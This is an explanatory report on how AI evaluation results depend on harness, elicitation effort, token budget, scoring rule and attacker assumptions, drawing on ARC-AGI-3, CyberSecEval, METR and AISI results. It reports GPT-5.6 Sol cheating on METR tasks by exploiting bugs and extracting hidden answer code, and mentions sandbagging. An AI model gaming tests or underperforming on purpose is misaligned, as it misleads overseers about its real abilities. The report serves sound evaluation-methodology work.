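# Stating AI evaluation results together with elicitation effort and threat assumptions

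## What an evaluation result depends on

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how well the safeguards around it hold when someone tries to get past them. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and outside organisations often run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and how tightly to guard it. Published results often conclude flatly that the model cannot do something or that a safeguard is robust, which is a broader claim than the test behind it. In an early 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy used the word "evaluation" for the whole process of measurement, including the test conditions, the tasks, the grading and the reporting. A change in any of these can change the result. Conditional reporting means publishing a result together with the conditions that produced it: the version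 of the model, the prompts and tools, the effort spent, and the kind of attacker the testers assumed.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence, published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

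The main difference was the software around the model. To play a game of several hundred moves, a language model needs a program that shows it the board, passes on its move, and determines how much of the past it will see next time. ARC Prize calls this program a harness. Its Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The model writes notes and chooses which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage long conversations. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it grows too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

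OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why this matters so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support this finding.

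The two headline scores for Astra also differ in a second respect. The 62.7% came from a run at maximum reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers) and the 99.9% from a run at high effort, one of the lower settings. ARC Prize's full results, here with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars, allow a cleaner comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
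|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the harness changes the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 45 at high effort. The effort setting matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Scores with the Standard harness don't rise steadily with effort, as Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so we can't conclude much from the difference between 98.6% and 99.9%. Luck could also explain part of the odd result at low effort.

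ARC Prize says the harnesses address different questions. One is how models compare under the same bare conditions, and the other is how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. The foundation now reports both scores, with labels. François Chollet, one of its founders, had said in July which harnesses he considered acceptable, in remarks that appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark and allowed general settings open to every paying developer. He accepted that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, provided that "the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

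The comparison that spread after the launch omitted the harness labels and set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but much smaller than the one readers took away. Both published numbers were accurate, and the error was comparing them without their conditions.

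### The vocabulary of conditional claims

Elicitation is what testers do to bring out a model's capabilities. It includes writing better prompts, providing tools, letting the model try many times, and fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples). Preserving Astra's reasoning between moves was also elicitation. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act in many steps. Both of ARC Prize's harnesses are scaffolds. A third scaffold, called PRO-LONG, went much further by letting Astra write and run its own code. For one maze game, Astra built a route-finder and a program to predict how patrolling guards would move. ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who provided the human baseline had no such help.

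A capability claim states what a model can or cannot do. Many capability claims appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, states that none of the three models it covers reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A robustness claim states that a safeguard holds against people trying to defeat it, such as "This filter blocks requests for help with nerve agents, even disguised ones."

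Developers usually support robustness claims with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. A red-teamer might spend a week rewriting a forbidden request as a short story, then as a piece of code, then in Welsh. How well the results support a robustness claim depends on the attacker model, meaning the stated assumptions about an adversary's skill, access, time, money and goal. One attacker model might describe a student with an ordinary paid account and a free weekend, and another an intelligence service that has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A safety filter might stop the student every time but offer no protection against the intelligence service, which can run the model without it.

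### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A success in a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice computer system. If it gets in, they know it can do at least that. If it fails, it might lack the ability, but the cause might also be a poor prompt, a missing tool, a harness that wiped the model's memory, bad luck, or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that demonstrated performance is a lower bound on what a model can do. The Astra results show how loose that bound can be. A tester with only the Standard harness would have correctly recorded 62.7% at maximum effort, and could not have known from that number that the same model at the same setting could reach 98.6%.

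Safety decisions usually need the opposite kind of bound. Write P(E, N) for the performance a model shows with elicitation E and effort N, and C for the best performance it could show with any elicitation and any amount of effort. Leaving aside luck and faulty scoring, every test gives

P(E, N) ≤ C.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at some level T. A single result at or above T shows that the model has reached it. To show that the model is below T, a developer must establish that C < T, which does not follow from P(E, N) < T. The difference between C and P(E, N) is the elicitation gap, which the test that produced P(E, N) does not directly measure.

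Barnett and Thiergart take this to be a fundamental limit. They argue that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have brought out everything a model can do, and that later fine-tuning or a better scaffold may let it succeed where it failed before. Open Philanthropy sounds more hopeful in its call for proposals, where it asks for evaluations that establish reliable upper bounds on what AI agents can do "within available budgets." The two positions are closer than they look, because a bound within a budget covers only the methods and money that somebody could actually use, which makes it much weaker than a bound on C.

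Barnett and Thiergart allow for the same idea when the concern is misuse by people. Evaluators then need to consider only what human attackers could get out of the model, so C can be replaced by a smaller quantity, the best that a particular attacker A could reach. If the evaluators searched harder and better than A can, their failure to find a capability is evidence about what A could reach. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably meet this standard for amateurs but may not for a state, whose abilities are partly secret. Evaluators can gain an advantage from things attackers lack, such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training, but they lose much of it if someone steals the weights. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart judged that evaluations did not yet meet the standard. The argument does not extend to a model that pursues its own aims, since such a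 model might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out.

A failed search can support an upper bound on what a given attacker could get the model to do. The bound is only as strong as the search was thorough, which is partly a question of statistics. The claim "The model cannot do X" leaves out both the attacker and the thoroughness of the search.

### The general form

A conditional claim puts them back. In its general form it reads:

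> Model version M, with elicitation E and effort N, scored by rule S, against attacker A, did or did not show X.

For Astra's lower headline score, M is GPT-6 Astra, E is the Standard harness, and N is one run at maximum reasoning effort, which cost $26,098. S is ARC Prize's scoring rule, and X is a score of 62.7% on games that ARC Prize keeps private. A is empty because the test is a set of puzzle games and involves no attacker. Changing M, E, N or S can change the result even if the product name stays the same.

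M is the least obvious of them, because one name can cover several systems. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, both the final version and one it described as "railfree", presumably with safety restrictions removed. A refusal from the final version would be weak evidence of what the railfree one can do. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing benchmark results for Llama 4 from an internal build that differed from the model it released, according to The Next Web. OpenAI also adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models after it saw them become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), according to system-card passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so a red-teaming result from before the adjustment applies to a different system from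 the one on sale.

The two harnesses show the effect of E, which is not limited to Astra. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia.

The effort figure N needs a unit, because "high effort" could mean reasoning, dollars, attempts or hours of skilled staff time, and a reader who has one of these cannot work out the rest. In the Standard harness alone, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. Cost tended to fall as reasoning increased, and the run with no reasoning cost nearly twice as much as the run at maximum. A general policy is not a safe substitute for the figures. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in the table cost more than that.

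METR's results for Sol show how much the scoring rule, S, can change a result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by METR's definition, exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. The case also shows that a recorded success is evidence of ability only if the scoring rule has identified it correctly. METR adds that the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so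 E and S are not fully separable.

An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of moves a player makes with a human baseline, so Astra's 62.7% does not mean that it solved 62.7% of the games. ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

The threat assumptions (A) matter whenever a claim concerns misuse or a safeguard. If a filter survives a month of attempts by people who can only type into a chat window, the result supports a claim about attackers with that access and roughly that much patience. It doesn't support a claim about someone who has stolen the weights, even though the model, the filter and the test record are the same.

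Finally, a result depends on X, the thing tested for. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had scored 97.1% with a hand-crafted harness on a game the harness's builders knew, and 0% on one they did not. The first result could fairly have been summarized as "Opus 4.6 can play these games", but that summary would have wrongly predicted the second. Claims in system cards often generalize further, from a set of test tasks to a broad threshold such as AI self-improvement. METR made a judgement of this kind when it concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It did not trust its own time-horizon figures, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities.

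## How far measured capability shifts with elicitation

A model's published capability score often rises later, even though the model has not changed. Later testers may have used better prompts, tools or scaffolding, let the model work for longer, or scored the same work by a different rule. It helps to distinguish these causes because a reader who suspects that the budget was too small can ask for a longer run, but can't ask for a technique that hasn't been discovered yet.

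### A benchmark revised in two months

In April 2024 Meta released *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests, some of which ask a model to find and exploit flaws in how programs handle memory. In these tasks the model received the source code of a C++ program and had to reply with a single string of input that would break it. It could not write out any reasoning or run the program. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the "buffer overflow" tasks, in which the model has to overfill a block of memory so that the program prints a score it could not normally reach. Meta's researchers concluded that language models needed to improve before they could do well on the benchmark, and that in their present state they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or cyber defence.

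Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran these tasks with a scaffold called Naptime, which gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps per attempt. A program checked whether the attack had worked. They gave the model up to 20 independent attempts and counted a success in any of them. GPT-4 Turbo now scored 1.00 on buffer overflow.

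They published enough intermediate results to show where the gains came from. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Condition | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Original prompt, better crash detection, 1 attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts (memory corruption with better crash detection) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
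| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The Naptime scaffold accounts for most of the rise on buffer overflow. One attempt with it scored much higher than 20 attempts with the original prompt, which never produced more than a partial solution.

The memory corruption tasks, in which the model has to crash a program, are more complicated. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a tool that catches memory errors a program might otherwise survive. This doubled the score from 0.16 to 0.32 with the same model and the same prompt, so half of the new score came from a change in what counted as a crash. Naptime added just four points at one attempt, and repetition did much more. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs contained an easy way to crash them that the test's designers had not intended. With that removed, the best score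 fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On the repaired tasks, with the same crash detection and 20 attempts each, the scaffold raised the score from 0.32 to 0.55. That is a large gain but much smaller than the rise from 0.16 to 0.76. (Project Zero's own summary compares 0.76 with 0.24, but 0.24 was the previous best score by any model.)

The gain also varied from model to model. Naptime barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 on buffer overflow after 20 attempts, compared with 0.19 with the original prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, raised its score to as much as 0.72, a larger gain than the tools had produced.

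Glazunov and Brand agreed with Meta that language models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. But Meta's claim that models did badly on this benchmark was proved wrong within two months. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration," a description that fits the 0.05 score well.

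### How much elicitation adds

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, since ten points on a maths test may be worth more or less than ten points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting them into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a score p, and some improvement in how people use or fine-tune it raises the score to p*. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that reaches p* without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is then

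CEG = C′ / C.

Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys techniques applied after a model's initial training and measures each one by how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but running the improved system could cost far more than running the original. Asking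 a model to reason step by step matched more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks but cost about ten times as much per answer. Generating 100 solutions and picking the best matched more than a 26-fold increase on a maths benchmark, at 200 times the cost. Those two gains reflect a larger budget for running the model as well as better elicitation.

The gain also depends on the benchmark. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. Papers that introduce a technique also tend to test it where it works, so the sample probably overstates typical gains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, puts the gain at between five and twenty times the training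 compute in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. If that range comes from Davidson and colleagues, it omits the gains above 20.

In 2024 METR measured the effect directly by testing agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks, ranging from fixing servers to answering hard science questions. With a simple scaffold that could run commands, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time (±2) before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the version released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time (±6). That gain was about as large as the one METR got from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

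METR then tried to improve on the 30% success rate by adding tools, reworking the prompts, and training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38% (±6), but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise performance dramatically once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent on the same model.

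The study may overstate both gains, because METR chose tasks of middling difficulty, which exaggerates differences between agents, and spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It may also understate them, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service and left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks were also mostly harmless, and OpenAI may already have made the easy improvements on tasks like these. A dangerous capability that OpenAI had never trained for might have more room to improve.

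Inviting other teams can show what a single team has missed. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe a contest that their organisation, Palisade Research, helped to run in March 2025. AI agents and human teams competed for a $7,500 prize pool and had 48 hours to solve 20 hacking puzzles by finding a hidden string of text in each. Palisade had set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half of them, based on its own agent's results on older puzzles. That agent solved 14 of the 20, and four of the seven AI entries solved 19.

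Among those four entries, one team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17. Palisade's second entry was Claude Code, Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding agent, with a prompt for this kind of puzzle. Entrants chose their own systems, so differences between the underlying models may explain part of the gap between 14 and 19. Still, hours spent are evidently a poor measure of how good the elicitation was.

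Petrov and Volkov also cite a case in which five weeks of elicitation raised a score on InterCode-CTF, another set of hacking puzzles, from 40% to 92%. They attribute both figures to GPT-4o, but the 40% comes from a 2023 paper, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If an older model produced the 40%, some of the gain came from the newer model, which makes the case weaker evidence about elicitation.

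### Larger budgets

A tester can raise the budget without any ingenuity, by changing one number and paying for the extra usage. Budgets are usually counted in tokens, the chunks of text, typically a few letters long, that a model reads and writes.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports on tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, a security company. Until late 2025 most models soon got stuck, so testers lost little by stopping them early. Newer models kept solving tasks with 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so that for N tokens

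success rate ≈ a + b log₂ N,

where b is the gain per doubling. Each further gain therefore costs as much as everything spent up to that point. The individual runs were still cheap, at about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to pin down the true success rates.

The effect on time horizons is larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures them at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in horizons across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

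According to AISI, tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens and a one-hour task needs millions, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates a computer network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, without requiring any particular skill from the person running the model. The gains showed no sign of levelling off in the seven models it compared.

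Testers may take months to discover a capability that appears only at a higher token budget because they first set a low limit. If they instead run the model for 50 million tokens, they can also see what it had achieved by 2.5 million, so they can get both results in the same afternoon.

Outside cyber tasks the picture is mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five other benchmarks and compared the results at large budgets with those at the budgets testers commonly use:

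| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced maths | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
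| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because testers already use large budgets there. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger budget making no difference, since its limit was raised more than 600-fold.

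AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues tested a similar idea by letting models submit up to 999 answers and, in half of the runs, telling them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker sees at once whether an exploit worked, but less so for medical diagnosis, where a patient may not learn for months whether a chatbot was right.

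### Changed scoring rules

McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was right. When they rescored the runs in which models received no feedback, counting only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, although the models' outputs were the same. Scores fell most on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores did not change, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

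METR reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending only on how it counted cheating. This choice mattered more than usual because METR had detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. Counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplied the horizon by more than 20. That is a bigger change than AISI got from a 20-fold increase in budget, although the two horizons use different tasks and success rates. The 270-hour figure is therefore not evidence of capability that the lower figure missed.

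The middle estimate, about 71 hours, is so uncertain because METR discarded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The suite already had few long tasks, with only five of its 228 meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

Changing the scoring rule can also lower measured capability. METR (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 38% (±19) of a set of software tasks, according to automatic tests written by the projects' maintainers. METR then checked whether a maintainer could accept the code as it stood, failing it for any one of missing documentation, poor formatting, inadequate tests or code that would be hard to maintain. It concluded that the automatic tests had overestimated what the model could do. The 38% fairly measures whether the code worked, but many readers would have taken it to mean that the tasks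 were finished.

### When better scaffolding adds little

METR (2026) tested whether companies' own coding agents outperform scaffolds written by an outside evaluator, and found no statistically significant difference in either of two comparisons. Using Anthropic's Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with METR's ReAct scaffold, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. Using GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with a more elaborate METR scaffold. To check whether chance could explain the differences, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat the METR scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex did so in 14.5%.

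METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, 32 million instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed. AISI acknowledges that METR's results may limit how far its own findings on budgets apply to software engineering. Another possible explanation is that commercial coding agents are designed for a person to check in occasionally, and nobody does so in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR's adaptations of the two products were also still rough, but its earlier checks with other models had found no major improvement either.

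Newer models may need less scaffolding. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, the deliberately minimal scaffold Mini-SWE-Agent reportedly scores about 74% with a newer model on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 33% on the same benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more, according to figures from Pimpale and colleagues cited in Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). The newer model therefore scored higher with a minimal scaffold than the older one did with much more elicitation, but this doesn't show how much a better scaffold would improve the newer model's score. *Harness Engineering* presents diminishing returns as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

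Starace registered in advance a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. He tested it by running five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The gap between the best and worst scaffold for GPT-5.5 was only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. But for Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, the gap was 28 points on the harder questions. The prediction failed, although the weakest Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, had the largest gap on the easier questions.

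A software fault interrupted many of Opus's runs, mostly with the two more structured scaffolds, and the 28-point gap excludes those runs. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. On the easier questions, excluding them has the opposite effect, shrinking Opus's gap from 13 points to 3. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure. Starace worked alone and switched off extended reasoning in every model. The study is a weak basis for any exact number, but it is good evidence against assuming that the elicitation gap closes by itself as models improve.

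A newer model may need less help from a scaffold on ordinary coding tasks and still gain a lot from a longer run. In AISI's budget results, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. The harness can still matter on other tasks, since GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 36 points between two harnesses.

### Gains that do not carry over

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers adjust prompts and tools until a model passes a particular set of tasks, the score may reflect tuning to those tasks more than general ability. For example, the hand-crafted harness used with Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3 did not help on a game its builders did not know. The lower-bound rule from the previous section still holds for the tested tasks, since the model passed them, but it does not extend to other tasks of the same kind.

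Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 19 of 20 puzzles in one contest and, five days later, 5 of 62 in a much larger one called Cyber Apocalypse. The organisers of the first contest had chosen puzzles that an agent could solve on its own computer, to make it easy for AI teams to take part. About two-thirds of the puzzles in the second required connecting to another machine, which Palisade had not built its harness to do. The best AI entry, from the team that had spent 500 hours on its agent, solved 20 of the 62. The first score therefore overstates the entry's general hacking ability, and the second reflects a limit of the harness as well as the model's ability.

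The usual protection is to develop the elicitation on one set of tasks and report the score on another. In its 2024 study, METR used only tasks that had played no part in building its agents, which meant dropping some tasks. Under AISI's protocol, researchers should start from a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, guard against data leakage (test material getting into the model's training or prompts), and allow for differences between the tasks they tuned on and the tasks they report. Researchers share both failed and successful attempts, so that colleagues know which techniques others have tried on a model before they conclude that it cannot do something.

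## What a capability report needs to state

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence about the model unless readers know how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed, and outsiders usually have only the published report to tell them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for these reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They wrote it for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and they expect it to extend easily to hacking and other risks. Its 28 criteria cover only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if the company describes the test well enough for readers to see its flaws.

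### Adding the conditions one at a time

Suppose a fictional company announces that its new model, Heron 2, cannot carry out a network intrusion. The company states no conditions, and a reader would need about ten to judge the claim.

The reader first needs to know which version of Heron 2 the company tested. Companies sometimes test a snapshot of a model and then keep training it, so a weak result may describe a version that nobody will use. McCaslin and colleagues want a company to identify the version it tested, state whether it is the one on sale and, if not, estimate how much the two differ in ability. The hosting service can also affect the result. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities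 on different services, for instance because one of them limits how much text the model can read at once. With a version added, the claim becomes "The Heron 2 model that we released on 3 March did not carry out a network intrusion." The verb has changed too, because a test shows only what a model did.

Heron 2 may have refused to try. If the company doesn't say which safeguards were on, a reader can't tell a refusal from a lack of ability, and a refusal offers little protection once somebody finds a jailbreak. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to list the active safeguards, describe any attempts to get round them and the effort involved, and say how far refusals affected the result. They also recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The version with safeguards can score higher, as it did in two tests in OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, possibly because the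 training that removed the refusals also did some damage. Heron 2's developer therefore tests both versions and reports, "Neither the Heron 2 model that we released on 3 March nor a copy trained not to refuse carried out a network intrusion."

"Network intrusion" could mean guessing one employee's password or taking over a bank, so the claim also needs a task and a scoring rule. Under STREAM, a company reports the number of questions, the form of the answers, the qualifications of whoever wrote the marking scheme, and a sample question with a note on whether it is typical. Even small changes to a test can make scores hard to compare. OpenAI once made the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark, open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. A reader who didn't know this and compared the new score with older ones would have underrated the model.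 If an AI model does the marking, readers also need to know whether anyone compared its marks with a human expert's, since AI graders can favour answers from their own model family. For Heron 2, a simple program can do the marking, and the claim is now that neither version "took control of the main server in any of five simulated office networks."

The report should also describe the prompts, tools and scaffold. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a model reached the limit of its ability or had a poor prompt and no way to run code. McCaslin and colleagues require at least a list of the methods and, for full credit, an account of how the testers designed their prompts, with examples if possible. The International Network adds that testers should record the settings they tried and abandoned. Testers usually tune on some tasks and keep the rest for the final test, and the Network suggests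 starting with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Heron 2's testers follow this advice, developing their prompts on 15 networks before running the final test on five others. They give the model a command line, standard hacking tools and a scaffold that keeps notes.

A company can also help readers by publishing results under several set-ups. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a model averages 47.3% with the standard elicitation, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with the extra scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers. Readers can see from these figures that the score was still rising when the testers stopped.

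The budget includes the number of attempts as well as the number of tokens. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, gives an example from Google DeepMind, which reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. The arithmetic explains why attempts matter so much. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

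1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A capability report needs to state how many attempts the model got at each task. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, and a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell which of these rates a report gives. Anthropic at one stage planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model until it succeeded far more often. The report should also state the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, though the International Network points out that answers vary somewhat even at zero. Heron 2 gets 20 runs on each network and up to 50 million tokens per run.

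A company should also say whether it fine-tuned the model for the task and, if so, on what data. The phrase "custom fine-tuning" is too vague on its own, since it could mean an afternoon's work on a few dozen examples or a month's work on thousands. If the testers did no fine-tuning, the result is weak evidence of what someone who can fine-tune the model could do with it. Heron 2's developer reports that it trained one copy not to refuse but gave neither version any extra training in hacking.

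Testers' skill and time are easy to leave out of a report because neither is a software setting. In STREAM's model answer, six full-time researchers work on elicitation for eight weeks, outside red-teamers spend 120 hours on adversarial prompts, and subject experts give 40 hours of advice. Outside evaluators often get much less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with a few days has little chance to design its own tests, find its own bugs and run everything again. Palisade's hacking contest showed that hours are only a rough guide, so a report also needs to state the testers' background. For example, two professional penetration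 testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, spent 60 hours each on Heron 2.

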